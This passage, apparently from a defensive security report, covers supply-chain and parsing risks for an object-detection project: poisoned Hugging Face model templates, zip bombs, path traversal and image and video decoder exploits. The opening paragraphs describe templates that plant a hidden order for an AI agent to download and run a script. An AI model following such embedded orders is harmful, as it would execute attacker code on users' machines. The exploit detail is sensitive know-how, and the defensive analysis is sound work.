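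ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes five models. Three could insert a hidden order for an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows program hidden after the weights, and their templates made the model begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. Loading the files did nothing by itself. A user had to paste the command into a terminal, or an agent needed permission to run commands. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but some came before the attacker added the command, so the total isn't a count of victims.

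The count of five in 3.27 million is a lower bound for one kind of attack. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden after the weights in GGUF files, so it doesn't measure how many repositories contain malicious pickles or loading scripts. It also covered a single day and missed anything Hugging Face had already removed, so the yearly total could be much higher. Nobody knows how long malicious repositories stay online on average, but if they stayed up for three days, like the one in March, five at any given moment would mean about 600 in a year.

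The count also depends on the definition of "malicious". *Canary*, an unsigned web page, claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Its count includes templates that secretly change or suppress a model's output, which may explain the higher number. The five cases do show that attackers use this method and that existing scanners can miss it, since ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert.

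Little of the template attack applies to an object detector, which has no chat template and doesn't write text that a user might paste into a terminal. Somebody could hide a program in a detector's weights file, but other code would have to extract and run it. The pickles, Python scripts and copied names are just as useful against detector teams, as is changing a model after upload. The account that published the two models with the hidden program uploaded them with clean templates on November 22 and replaced the templates four days later. A scan applies only to the version it examined, so a team should scan the exact files it will load and pin that revision.

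### Formats that cannot call functions

Using a weight format that contains no executable instructions is more reliable than scanning. Qin and colleagues distinguish code-based formats such as pickle from data-based formats, which allow only predefined kinds of content.

Safetensors is a data-based format for weights. A file begins with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader checks the header and makes the numbers available under those names. The format gives an attacker no way to call a Python function. The loader also rejects a file if its tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, which, as Düzgün points out, prevents an attacker from hiding a program after the weights. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits.

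The safetensors loader is still a parser and could have bugs, though a simple format leaves less room for them. The header can also hold free text, which is harmless unless another program evaluates it. Most of the remaining risk is outside the file. The format doesn't describe how the layers fit together, so the structure must come from Python code or a configuration file. The attacks on Uni2TS and FlexTok used the settings that accompanied safe weights.

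An ONNX file stores the weights together with the network's structure, which it describes as a graph of standard operations such as convolution and addition. A separate program called a runtime carries out these operations, so the machine on the building site needs neither a pickle file nor the Python classes that built the model.

An ONNX runtime is a much larger program than a safetensors loader because it has to implement every operation and handle any graph the file describes. A valid graph can also need more memory than the machine has. If a model uses custom operations, the operator must install a library of compiled code to run them, and should trust that library no more than any other program. Large models may keep their weights in separate files, which the ONNX file refers to by path, so the runtime must check that those paths stay inside the model's folder. Kellas and colleagues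 noted that ONNX permits some operations that attackers could abuse in particular settings, but they knew of no real attacks.

Metadata in either format is a risk because a program may evaluate it as code, which Ultralytics' library once did with metadata from exported models. Neither format helps detect a backdoor in the weights.

The helmet project can use ONNX for deployment, but Ultralytics' library can't continue training from an ONNX file. For training, the engineers can save the weights they extract on the disposable machine as safetensors. Publishers often keep the old pickle file for compatibility. If a repository offers both pickle and safetensors, the engineers should download only the safetensors file, so that a loading script can't fall back to the pickle and bring back the risk the team was trying to avoid.

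## Dataset archives

The helmet project can get its weights in a format that holds only numbers, but its dataset comes in a ZIP archive, which can hold any kind of file under any name. Extracting an archive doesn't normally run anything inside it, but the extracted files can fill the disk, land in the wrong folder, or reach a program that runs them.

### From download to folder

A ZIP archive holds compressed files, called members, and a directory that lists each member's name, compressed size, expanded size and position. Whoever makes the archive can put false information in this directory.

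When the firm starts training with the archive's web address, Ultralytics' library works in this order, as of November 2026:

1. It requests the file and reads the download size that the server states. If that is more than 1 MiB (about a million bytes), it checks that the disk has room for one and a half times as much.
2. It saves the download under a temporary name and compares its length with the stated size.
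3. If the server compressed the file for transfer, the library undoes that compression.
4. It reads the member names and chooses a destination. If all the members share one top-level folder, that folder goes straight into the datasets folder. Otherwise the library makes a new folder named after the archive.
5. It checks each name and writes the file, or skips the file if the name is unsafe.

The sender supplies nearly all the information in these steps. The server reports the download size, and the archive's author chooses the number, names and types of the files. The library has no list of permitted file types, so an archive that should contain photographs and text labels can also contain a Python script, a pickled checkpoint or a forged label cache.

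### How far 10 MB can expand

ZIP files usually use DEFLATE, a compression method that replaces repeated data with short references to an earlier copy. zlib's *Technical Details*, which documents a standard DEFLATE library, derives a maximum compression ratio of 1,032 to 1. Each reference consists of a length and a distance, which take at least one bit each, and it can reproduce at most 258 bytes. Two bits can therefore produce 258 bytes, and one byte can produce 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes. When zlib's developers compressed 50 MB of zeros, the result was about 49 KB.

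A 10 MB archive with a compression ratio of 1,032 to 1 expands to about 10.3 GB. An archive built to expand this much is called a decompression bomb or zip bomb.

Fifield (2019), in *A better zip bomb*, far exceeded this ratio by making the archive's members overlap. Many members share the same compressed data instead of each having its own, as in an ordinary archive, so the extracting program expands that data again for each member. If half of the file holds the shared data and the other half holds the entries that refer to it, doubling the file's size doubles both the number of entries and the output of each, so the total output quadruples.

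| What a 10 MB archive contains | Expanded size |
|---|---|
| Typical data, at 2:1 to 5:1 | 20 to 50 MB |
| Separate members at DEFLATE's limit | 10.3 GB |
| Overlapping members | 281 TB |

Extraction programs can detect the overlap. Adler (2019), in *Detect and reject a zip bomb using overlapped entries*, changed the unzip program to record which parts of the file each member covers and reject the archive if any two members overlap. Python's ZIP module has had a similar check since early 2024. These checks don't stop the 10.3 GB bomb, which is a valid archive. A valid archive can expand even further, because Python also opens ZIP members compressed with bzip2, LZMA or Zstandard, which can exceed DEFLATE's compression ratio on very repetitive data.

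Contributors to Python's bug tracker (2019) discussed whether the ZIP module should detect ZIP bombs, and favoured a warning in the documentation instead. That is reasonable for a general-purpose library, whose developers can't know how large a legitimate archive might be. A team that has ordered 1,000 photographs can set a limit based on the size it expects.

### Finding 8 and the size of the download

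In finding 8, Crighton and colleagues describe how YOLOv7 downloads and unzips a file from whatever address the dataset's YAML gives. In their scenario, an attacker changes the address, the user doesn't inspect the YAML closely, and a zip bomb halts the program.

The short-term advice is to validate the archive before unzipping it, for example by refusing files that are too large. If that refers to the size of the download, the check doesn't work. Ten megabytes is small for an image dataset, so a limit low enough to stop the bomb would also stop most real datasets.

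A program could instead add up the expanded sizes in the archive's directory before extracting anything. This is quick and catches any bomb with an accurate directory. The attacker may have falsified those sizes, so the program should also count the bytes as it writes them and stop at the limit. The Python library safetar does this for TAR archives, another common format for datasets.

A limit on the compression ratio also works well for image datasets. JPEG and PNG files are already compressed, so an archive of photographs barely expands when extracted, and one that expands a hundredfold is almost certainly not the dataset the firm ordered.

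The decompression bomb in the reviewers' scenario is an odd choice of attack, because anyone who can edit the YAML could take over the machine by putting a shell command in the same field. A bomb is more useful to someone who controls the archive but not the YAML, such as an intruder on the server that hosts the archive. Restricting the permitted addresses, which the reviewers suggest for the long term, wouldn't stop that intruder. Their alternative, verifying the download before unzipping it, would work if the checksum comes from somewhere other than that server.

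### The missing limit in Ultralytics' library

Ultralytics' current code doesn't limit an archive's expanded size, compression ratio or number of files. Its disk check requires 15 MB of free space for a 10 MB archive, but such an archive can expand to 10.3 GB. A disk with 5 GB free passes the check, and the extracted files then fill it. An archive just under 1 MiB gets no disk check, though it can expand to about 1 GB.

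A decompression bomb can also be hidden in the transfer compression, which the code undoes before the library opens the archive. The code reads the download 1 MiB at a time and expands each piece in memory without a limit, so a single piece could take up about 1 GB. A machine with little memory may therefore crash even if its disk has plenty of room.

If a full disk stops extraction halfway, the files already written stay in the destination folder. On the next attempt, the ZIP extraction code logs a warning and returns the folder as it is, because it isn't empty. The firm could then train on part of its dataset, with only that warning in the log to show it.

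### Names and links that lead outside the folder

A member's name is a path, such as "images/001.jpg". In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and a leading slash means "start from the top of the disk". If a program joins a name containing either of these to the destination folder without checking it, the archive's creator can choose where on the disk the file goes, which is called path traversal.

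The attacker's code runs only when another program later runs the file it was written to. A replaced login script, for example, runs at the next login. A detector project has less conspicuous targets, such as the checkpoint an interrupted run will resume from, or a dataset YAML with a script in its "download" field. The attacker has to guess a path that exists and that the extracting account can write to, which is easier when everyone installs the software in the same place.

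TAR archives can also contain links. A symbolic link redirects any program that opens it to another path. An attacker can make the first member a symbolic link named "images" that points to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and make the next member a file with a path inside "images". Both names look harmless, but extracting the second member writes the file to that other folder. A hard link gives an existing file a second name, so writing to the link can change the original.

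According to the documentation for Python's *tarfile* module, its "data" filter refuses device files, links to absolute paths and anything that would end up outside the destination. This filter became the default in Python 3.14. Earlier versions extracted files as the archive specified unless the programmer chose a filter. The documentation also warns that the filters don't prevent denial of service, and it warns against extracting untrusted archives without inspecting them first.

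For ZIP files, Python removes leading slashes and any ".." components, so it extracts the file inside the destination folder under a slightly different name. External programs vary more in how they handle these paths. Corgea's *BBOT* describes a security tool that left path checks to whichever tar program the machine had. With GNU tar older than 1.34, which many container images still include, extracting a malicious archive could write files outside the destination folder.

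YOLOv7 also relies on an external program, unzip, and extracts archives into the parent of the current folder. If the user starts training from the project's folder, as in Crighton and colleagues' example commands, that parent also contains YOLOv7's source code. An archive member can reach the source code without any ".." in its name if its top-level folder has the same name as the project's folder. By default, unzip asks before replacing an existing file, but it adds new ones without asking, and Python might import one of them in a later run. The reviewers classify finding 8 as denial of service only, so their classification seems too narrow.

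### Ultralytics' two repairs

Aikido's *ultralytics is vulnerable to Improper File Handling* (2026) lists versions 8.0.30 to 8.4.41 of the library as affected and rates the risk as high. It warns that an attacker could overwrite files or place new ones where they don't belong. Version 8.4.42 fixed this by refusing archive members that would land outside the intended folder and skipping links and other dangerous TAR members. It also rejects unsafe paths in "ul://" addresses, which refer to Ultralytics' own platform. The changelog for that release mentions fixes for findings from Snyk, a code scanner, which may be how the weakness was found.

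ZIP extraction was probably the smaller part of the weakness, because an older copy of Ultralytics' code on Hugging Face already skips any entry with ".." in its name, and Python removes leading slashes itself. That copy belongs to YOLOv12, a separate project, so upgrading the ultralytics package doesn't change it. Teams that run such copies need to check the extraction code in each one.

The current code converts each file's destination to its full path, following any links already on the disk, and checks whether the result is inside the permitted folder. When it finds an unsafe name, it skips that file and continues. Stopping would be better, because there is no legitimate reason for a dataset to contain such a name, and its presence makes the other files suspect.

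A TAR archive can also do damage without writing outside the permitted folder. The code extracts it into the datasets folder, which may already hold other datasets, and overwrites existing files without confirmation. An archive from one publisher could therefore replace another dataset's labels or YAML file. The ZIP code avoids this by default because it skips an archive whose destination already contains files.

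The other repair concerns NDJSON datasets, which have a record for each image instead of an archive. The library converts them to ordinary files and folders, and the file names and class names in the records used to influence where those files went. Since version 8.4.96, according to Ultralytics' release announcement, the library has built each file name from the record's position in the list. Classification datasets, which keep each class in its own folder, now get numbered folders, and a hidden file preserves the real class names. This is more reliable than checking names for dangerous parts, because text from the dataset no longer reaches the path. It would work for archives too if the library also updated any references to the old names.

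### Similar flaws in other dataset tools

*Not So Clear*, by the security company HiddenLayer, reported six flaws in ClearML, a platform for tracking machine-learning projects. One flaw let a malicious dataset write files anywhere on a user's system. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-24591*, the dataset's links to external files determined the path. ClearML fixed this in version 1.14.2. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1258* (2026), dated July 2026, describes the same flaw under another number, as OSV's *CVE-2024-24591* (2024) shows.

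The later ClearML flaw was in a function called safe_extract. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-8917* (2025), the function mishandled symbolic and hard links, so extracting an archive could write files outside the intended folder and perhaps cause code execution by overwriting an important file. Version 2.0.2 fixed it. The medical-imaging toolkit MONAI already had a safe extraction function, but one of its download routes called Python's ordinary one instead, according to OSV's *GHSA-9rg3-9pvr-6p27*. A reviewer therefore has to look for every place where a program extracts an archive, and can't assume a function is safe because of its name.

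In Hugging Face's Datasets library, path traversal let an attacker read files rather than write them. A folder of images can come with a metadata file whose "file_name" field links each record to an image. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) reports that versions up to 5.0.0 joined this field to the dataset's folder without checking it, so a record could refer to any file the program could read. The library copied that file into its output when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to Hugging Face. If the helmet firm cleaned up such a dataset and published the result, it could expose one of its own private files. An archive containing this dataset would pass every extraction check, because the dangerous path is text inside an ordinary metadata file.

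exploitDog's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes another flaw in the same library, in which the archive can be entirely innocent. Someone with an account on a shared machine places symbolic links where the library is about to extract files, and the library follows them. Extracting into a new folder that no other user can write to prevents this.

Ray, a library for spreading work across many machines, had the most serious flaw of the group. It can read WebDataset archives, which are TAR files that hold the parts of each training example side by side. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-57516* (2026), Ray decoded each member based on its extension, opening .pkl and .pickle files with Python's pickle loader, and .pt and .pth files with PyTorch's restriction switched off. An attacker could therefore run code by adding one such file to an archive of images. The code ran while Ray was sampling the data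 to determine its structure, before the user's program had received any rows.

Ray's developers fixed this in version 2.56.0. In the previous release, they had fixed a similar flaw in the code for Parquet, another format, but left the WebDataset code unchanged. A list of permitted file types would have stopped the attack, but checks on paths and links wouldn't have, since Ray decoded the members without needing to write them to disk.

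### Extracting a dataset step by step

The helmet project can extract archives itself and give the training script the extracted folder. Python's advice on inspecting TAR files covers most of the checks the project needs, and nearly all of it also applies to ZIP files.

1. **Set a quota.** Create a new, empty folder on a volume with a fixed size, and set limits on memory and processor time. Construction-PPE has fewer than 1,500 images and one label file for each, so a limit of 5,000 files is generous. Limit the size of each file as well as the total, and count the bytes during extraction.
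2. **Check every name.** Refuse the whole archive if any name is absolute, contains "..", is unusually long or uses characters outside a short permitted list. Also refuse duplicates, including names that differ only in capital letters, because a later file can overwrite an earlier one.
3. **Refuse links.** Accept only ordinary files and folders. An image dataset has no need for symbolic links, hard links or device files.
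4. **Allow only the expected types.** For this project, these are the agreed image formats, .txt labels and one YAML file. The list leaves out .py, .pkl, .pt and .cache files. An extension doesn't prove what a file contains, so images still need safe decoding, and even a valid one can expand to an enormous number of pixels.
5. **Extract in an unprivileged process.** Use an account that has no keys or network access and can write only to the new folder. The checks in steps 2 to 4 should run under this account too, because a program has to parse the archive to list its members.

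If any step fails, the engineers should delete the new folder instead of keeping the files that passed. If every step succeeds, they can move the folder into the datasets folder under a name of their own choosing and replace the publisher's YAML with the firm's stripped-down copy.

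## Image and video decoders

Once a detector is in service, its operator can refuse most kinds of outside file, but not the images and video that the detector has to process. The helmet firm can write its own configuration, convert its weights once and stop downloading datasets. But if site managers and subcontractors upload photographs and phone videos, people the firm has never met choose the bytes that its decoders read.

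### From an upload to a C library

A Python program usually opens an uploaded photograph with Pillow or OpenCV, a computer-vision library. Both leave much of the decoding to older C libraries, such as libjpeg-turbo for JPEG, libwebp for WebP and OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000. Python raises an error if code tries to write past the end of a list. C doesn't check for this, so a mistake in a decoder can overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the picture in memory.

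Pillow and OpenCV identify an image's format from its contents, not its filename, so a file called site.jpg can reach the WebP decoder. An upload form that accepts only names ending in .jpg therefore doesn't limit which decoders an attacker can reach.

OpenCV usually relies on FFmpeg, a collection of media software, to read video files. FFmpeg first reads the container, such as AVI or MOV, which holds the compressed video and identifies its codec, or compression method. It then starts the decoder for that codec. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) explains that libavcodec, FFmpeg's decoding library, has decoders for hundreds of codecs, and that a bug in any of them is reachable from any application that processes the matching format. YOLOv7's list of eight video extensions does little to limit which decoders a file can reach, because an AVI file can hold video in many codecs.

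### How a wrong length becomes a write outside a buffer

PixelSmash is JFrog's name for CVE-2026-8461, a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a codec for video editing. Many video formats store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the height and width. The decoder therefore reserves a colour buffer (a block of memory) with half as many rows as the frame.

MagicYUV divides each frame into horizontal slices, and the file sets the number of rows per slice. In JFrog's example, the frame has 32 rows, so the colour buffer has 16, numbered 0 to 15. The slice height is set to 31, which makes two slices. The decoder halves 31 and rounds the result up to 16. It therefore starts writing the second slice's colour at row 16, just past the end of the buffer. If the frame is 1,280 pixels wide, that row contains 640 bytes, all of which the file's author can choose.

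According to JFrog's *FFmpeg is vulnerable to a Heap Out-of-Bounds Write in the MagicYUV Decoder* (2026), the decoder checked the slice height only against the largest integer the program can store. FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixes the flaw. The standard MagicYUV encoder never produces the slice heights that cause the error, so a stricter check doesn't reject legitimate videos.

The effect of the extra bytes depends on what they overwrite. Often the program crashes. In FFmpeg, the memory just after the picture can hold the address of a function that the program will call when it no longer needs the buffer. JFrog used a 50 KB video to replace that address and run commands on two servers, the media server Jellyfin and the file-sharing platform Nextcloud. Nobody had to play the video, because both servers open new files automatically to read their details or make a preview. A detector that processes everything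 in an upload folder also opens new files automatically.

JFrog calls this reliable remote code execution, but its demonstration had address space layout randomization (ASLR) switched off, and it acknowledges that the attack fails on a default Linux system. ASLR is a standard defence that puts a program's memory at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know which address to write. The crash still happens with ASLR on, so denial of service is the proven risk. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8461* lists the company's Enterprise Linux AI and OpenShift AI products as affected.

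### One WebP flaw in many programs

A decoder can also write outside a buffer even when every length in the file is correct. WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman codes, which represent common values with few bits and rare values with more. To decode them quickly, libwebp builds a first-level lookup table for up to eight bits of a code and second-level tables for the remaining bits of longer codes, which can have up to 15 bits.

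NVD's *CVE-2023-5129* explains that libwebp took its buffer size from a precomputed list that allowed only for first-level lookups. A crafted image could make the second-level tables outgrow the buffer, causing libwebp to write past its end. Comparing the sizes stated in a file with its contents would not have detected the attack, because the wrong size was in the decoder's own code.

The issuing authority later withdrew that record as a duplicate of CVE-2023-4863, the flaw's usual number. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-4863*, Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered the flaw on September 6, 2023. Attackers were already using it, according to a Google warning that GCVE reproduces. The fix first checks that the codes are valid, then reserves more memory if the table is too small, so unusual but valid images still open. Automotive Grade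 Linux later copied the fix into an older libwebp for cars.

Programs that contained their own copies of libwebp needed separate fixes. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) lists the fixed versions of libwebp and Chrome, and Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable* tracks a separate fix in Firefox. The security company Miggo lists Pillow as affected, and its *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3* covers the OpenCV package commonly used on servers.

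| Software | First version with the fix |
|---|---|
| libwebp | 1.3.2 |
| Chrome | 116.0.5845.187 |
| Firefox | 117.0.1 |
| Pillow | 10.0.1 |
| opencv-python-headless | 4.8.1.78 |

OSV's record also links to 90 advisories from Linux distributions and other suppliers. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4863* warns that the flaw affects image-processing servers as well as web browsers.

A detector project often has both Pillow and OpenCV installed, each with its own copy of libwebp. Updating the operating system's libwebp fixes neither copy, and updating Pillow doesn't update OpenCV's. pip-audit reports a vulnerable copy only if somebody has published an advisory for the package that contains it.

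### A video sent to a language-model server

vLLM is a program that runs language models and answers requests over a network. Some of these models accept images and video as well as text, so vLLM needs decoders too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), dated February 2, describes how an attacker could run commands on such a server by sending it the address of a malicious video.

The attacker first had to get past ASLR. When vLLM received an invalid image, Pillow raised an error whose message included a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that this leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

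OpenCV then passed the malicious video to its bundled copy of FFmpeg 5.1. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the flaw was in the JPEG 2000 decoder, which an attacker can reach with a video made of JPEG 2000 frames. The decoder keeps brightness in a large buffer and colour in smaller ones. A field in the file assigns each channel to a buffer, and the decoder didn't check that the data would fit. A file could therefore send the brightness data to a colour buffer, overwriting the memory beyond it.

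An address leak does little damage by itself, and a buffer overflow without a known address usually just causes a crash. JFrog had no practical leak to combine with the MagicYUV flaw, so its demonstration needed ASLR turned off.

The vLLM flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only on servers that run a video model. GitLab rates it 9.8 out of 10. A default installation requires no login, and even when the operator had set an access key, one route processed requests before checking it. The developers removed memory addresses from the error messages and moved to a newer version of OpenCV.

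The damage happened while the server was decoding the video, so the language model played no part in this attack. A detector that opens uploaded videos with the same OpenCV package runs the same decoder, and it can leak an address the same way if its web service passes Pillow's error messages on to users. The helmet project's upload service should therefore check who is sending a file before decoding it, log detailed errors privately, and tell the sender only that it couldn't read the file.

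The JPEG 2000 flaw seems to have been public almost five months before the vLLM advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), published on September 9, 2025, describes an overflow through the same field in FFmpeg versions before 8.0. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), last updated that October, the Linux distribution had fixed the flaw in version 24.04 but not in 22.04, 20.04 or 18.04, where it considered copying the fix into the older FFmpeg too intrusive.

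### Decoder flaws found by AI

AI agents are now finding such flaws in large numbers. In *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the security company depthfirst reports that its autonomous agent found 21 previously unknown flaws after Google and Anthropic had already analysed FFmpeg intensively. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) recalls that Anthropic's Mythos model had earlier made headlines by finding old bugs in FFmpeg and two operating systems.

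FFmpeg was a frequent source of memory errors long before this. An anonymous commenter in Hacker News' *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg* points to work from 2014 with fuzzers, programs that feed software altered files until something breaks, and argues that nobody should open untrusted media with FFmpeg outside a sandbox. An anonymous comment carries little authority, but depthfirst found flaws that repeated, well-funded searches had missed, which supports the advice. People still find flaws too, and JFrog credits the MagicYUV flaw to one of its researchers, Ori Hollander.

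Finding flaws faster helps users only if somebody can fix them. radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, has to parse untrusted files, as a decoder does. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent the project 372 reports at once, each with instructions for reproducing the flaw, and the maintainer, pancake, found no false positives. The project's policy is to disclose and fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but pancake is the only maintainer and works on it as a hobby.

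Before such a repair reaches a detector's operator, FFmpeg's developers have to write and release it, and OpenCV's packagers have to build a new package with the new FFmpeg. The operator then has to install that package and rebuild any container image that contains the old one. Debian lists several flaws in FFmpeg before 9.1, including a stack overflow, as still unfixed in four versions of its system, and has postponed the repairs for one of those versions. A team that upgraded to 8.1.2 for the MagicYUV fix needs to upgrade again to fix these flaws.

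A new package may contain an old decoder. According to a GitHub issue, the opencv-python 4.13.0.92 packages still contained FFmpeg 5.1, although OpenCV's build files had specified 8.0.1 since January 2026. The reporter suspected that the build system had reused an old build image. Vulnerability scanners flagged 14 known flaws in the packages. Such counts can be too high, because developers sometimes copy a fix into an old version without changing its main version number, but each flaw still needs checking.

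OpenCV (2026) released version 5.0.0.93 of the package on July 2, two weeks after JFrog's advisory on MagicYUV. Engineers can't tell from the package's version number whether that build includes the fix, so they should check the libraries inside the installed package. On Linux, a libavcodec file whose version begins with 59 belongs to FFmpeg 5.

Delays also help attackers, because a public fix shows them where the flaw is. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses "backport gaps", security fixes that are in a project's main code but not in a released version. Searching for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. The helmet project should therefore rebuild its decoder image regularly, perhaps weekly, instead of waiting for an advisory that names OpenCV. It should also assume that the current image contains flaws somebody else already knows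 about.

### Crashes from ordinary arithmetic

An attacker can stop a detector without exploiting a memory error. Finding 9 in the YOLOv7 review concerns a program that sends images and videos to a model on Triton. The program first scales each image to the network's input size, dividing by the image's width or height. Crighton and colleagues point out that the code never checks whether that dimension is zero, so a malformed image could stop the program.

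A decoder should not normally return a picture with no width, so that error may be hard to trigger. Valid pictures can cause a related problem, because the same code keeps the picture's proportions and rounds the new height down to a whole number. If the network's input is 640 pixels wide, a strip of 2,000 by 2 pixels should become 0.64 pixels high, which rounds down to zero, and OpenCV will not create an image with no height.

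These functions run in the client program, although the finding's title refers to the inference server, so Triton itself can keep serving other clients. But if one client handles every camera, all detection stops when that client stops.

These errors raise Python exceptions, which a program can catch, unlike memory corruption. The client should reject pictures with extreme proportions before scaling them, and treat any remaining exception as a failure of that picture only.

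### Oversized images

A valid image can also use up a machine's memory. A decoded colour image normally takes one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, so it needs width × height × 3 bytes. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 36 MB when decoded, however small its JPEG file is.

PNG uses DEFLATE, the same compression as most ZIP files. A blank PNG of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels can therefore be little more than 1 MB but take 1.2 GB of memory to decode. Converting the decoded image or reordering its colour channels can create a second copy of the same size. Decoding ten such uploads at once would need at least 12 GB.

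| Image or limit | Pixels | Memory at three bytes per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Typical network input, 640 × 640 | 0.4 million | 1.2 MB |
| Phone photograph, 4,000 × 3,000 | 12 million | 36 MB |
| Pillow's warning threshold | 89.5 million | 268 MB |
| Pillow's error threshold | 179 million | 537 MB |
| Blank PNG, 20,000 × 20,000 | 400 million | 1.2 GB |
| OpenCV's default limit | 1,074 million | 3.2 GB |

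Pillow checks the width and height in the header against its limit when it opens the file, so it can refuse the blank PNG before reserving memory for the pixels. It only gives a warning for images between its two thresholds, and that warning may go unnoticed in a server's log. OpenCV's limit is six times as high as Pillow's error threshold, and Ultralytics' library uses OpenCV to read ordinary images for prediction. A service that relies on Pillow's protection may therefore not have it for images sent by strangers.

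The library's compress_one_image function turns off Pillow's limit so that it can open very large images and shrink them to reduce the size of a dataset. Pillow keeps the limit in one process-wide setting, so it stays off for every image the same process later opens with Pillow. Raising the limit to a chosen maximum would have met the same need. Until the function is changed, engineers can run it in a separate process that exits when the function finishes.

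The helmet project needs far fewer than 89 million pixels per image. A limit of 50 million would accept most phone photographs and cap each decoded image at 150 MB. The project also needs limits on video length and the dimensions of each frame.

### What Ultralytics' image check tests

Before training, Ultralytics' library runs a function called check_image on each picture in a dataset. As Ultralytics' code shows, it works in this order:

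1. It opens the file with Pillow, which identifies the format and reads the header.
2. It calls Pillow's verify method, which looks for damage without decoding the pixels.
3. It works out the width and height, allowing for a tag that tells viewers to rotate the picture.
4. It requires at least 10 pixels in each direction.
5. It requires a format from its list of supported ones.
6. If the picture is a JPEG, it checks that the last two bytes are the standard end marker. If they aren't, it decodes the picture and saves a new copy in place of the original.

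These tests help find broken downloads, but they come too late to protect the decoders. The check itself fully decodes some images. If a WebP or TIFF file has a tag that turns it on its side, the function loads the whole image through OpenCV to find its dimensions. The function also fully decodes a JPEG that lacks its end marker, because it tries to repair the file.

check_image passes most other images without decoding their pixels, so passing doesn't prove that an image is safe to decode. The code that calls check_image catches Python exceptions, logs a message and skips the faulty image. It can't catch a memory error in C code, which may crash the whole process or let an attacker take it over.

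The function tests only training data, so the pictures a deployed detector receives don't go through it.

### Running the decoder where it can do little damage

The helmet project should decode pictures in a separate process. The upload service stores each file without opening it. A second process, the decoder worker, reads one file and returns pixels. The detector runs in a third process and never accesses the original file.

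The worker should run under an account with no keys, no network access and no right to read anything except the file it is decoding. An attacker who takes over the worker can then read only that file and can't send it anywhere. Linux can enforce these restrictions and block system calls that a decoder doesn't need, such as those that start other programs. A container alone isolates the worker less than it appears to if it has the default network access or shares a folder with the training job.

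The worker should return its output in the simplest possible form. For a network input of 640 by 640 pixels, it can return exactly 1,228,800 bytes of raw colour values. The detector checks the length and uses the bytes as numbers. If the worker returned a JPEG or a pickled array, an attacker who controlled the worker could use that file to attack the program that reads it. When the firm cleans a dataset before training, the worker should likewise return raw pixels, and a different process should save them as new image files.

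The operating system should limit the worker's memory and time. If images are limited to 50 million pixels, 1 GB of memory is enough for several copies of one. A time limit of a few seconds is enough for a photograph, but the limit for a video should depend on its permitted length. When a worker exceeds a limit or crashes, the service should discard the file, because retrying it automatically would repeat the attack.

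Accepting fewer formats also reduces the code a stranger can reach. The photograph service needs only JPEG and PNG, and the programmer can tell Pillow to try only those two. An FFmpeg build with one or two codecs is enough for video from most phones. JFrog recommends disabling the MagicYUV decoder at build time if a team can't upgrade. One project on SemanticDiff, a code-review site, builds OpenCV without FFmpeg, then checks that the package contains no bundled libraries. That would suit the photograph service, but a service that reads video needs another decoder.

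Isolation doesn't make the returned pixels trustworthy. An attacker who takes over a worker can change the pixels the detector receives for the current picture and for any later one that worker decodes. Starting a new worker for each file keeps the attack from spreading to other people's pictures.

### The cost in real time

Using a new worker for each uploaded file is practical because starting Python and loading OpenCV commonly takes a few tenths of a second, a delay that a site manager uploading a photograph will hardly notice.

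Starting a new worker for each frame is too slow for live video. At 30 frames per second, the system has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, including the detector's work. The worker therefore has to keep running, which loses the protection of a fresh start. Sending frames between processes also takes time. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 6.2 MB, and copying it takes about a millisecond on an ordinary computer. The worker can reduce this by first shrinking the frame to the network's input size, which leaves a fifth of the data, or by placing the frame in memory that both processes can read. Isolation adds perhaps 3 per cent to the time for each frame, though a separate virtual machine can add more.

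A crash is much more disruptive than this. If the worker takes half a second to restart, the detector misses 15 frames, and a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres. The new worker may then have to wait for the next keyframe, a complete picture that doesn't depend on earlier frames. Some cameras send one only every second or two. Keeping a spare worker running avoids the restart delay, but the spare may still have to wait for a keyframe.

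The detector should therefore report how old its latest frame is. Otherwise the alarm for missing helmets stays silent after a decoder crash, just as it does when everyone on the site is wearing a helmet.

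## Camera streams over RTSP and RTMP

The same decoders handle video from the helmet firm's site cameras and from uploaded files. With a camera, though, the detector must first connect, usually log in, and parse the protocol that carries the video. A live source also gives an attacker more control than a file does, because a hostile camera can adapt each reply to the detector's last request.

### How a detector opens a camera

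Most networked security cameras support RTSP, the Real Time Streaming Protocol. The operator gives the detector an address that begins with "rtsp://" and often includes a username and password. OpenCV typically passes this address to FFmpeg, which opens the stream in four steps:

1. It asks the camera to describe the stream. The camera replies with a short text that lists the tracks, their formats and an address for controlling each one.
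2. It sets up the tracks it wants and agrees with the camera on how their packets will travel.
3. It tells the camera to start playing.
4. It collects the packets, puts them in order and passes the compressed frames to the decoder.

The packets use another protocol, RTP (Real-time Transport Protocol), which gives each one a sequence number, a timestamp and a number that identifies the sender. The packets often travel separately from the RTSP commands, but they can also travel inside the RTSP connection, which OpenCV tries first by default.

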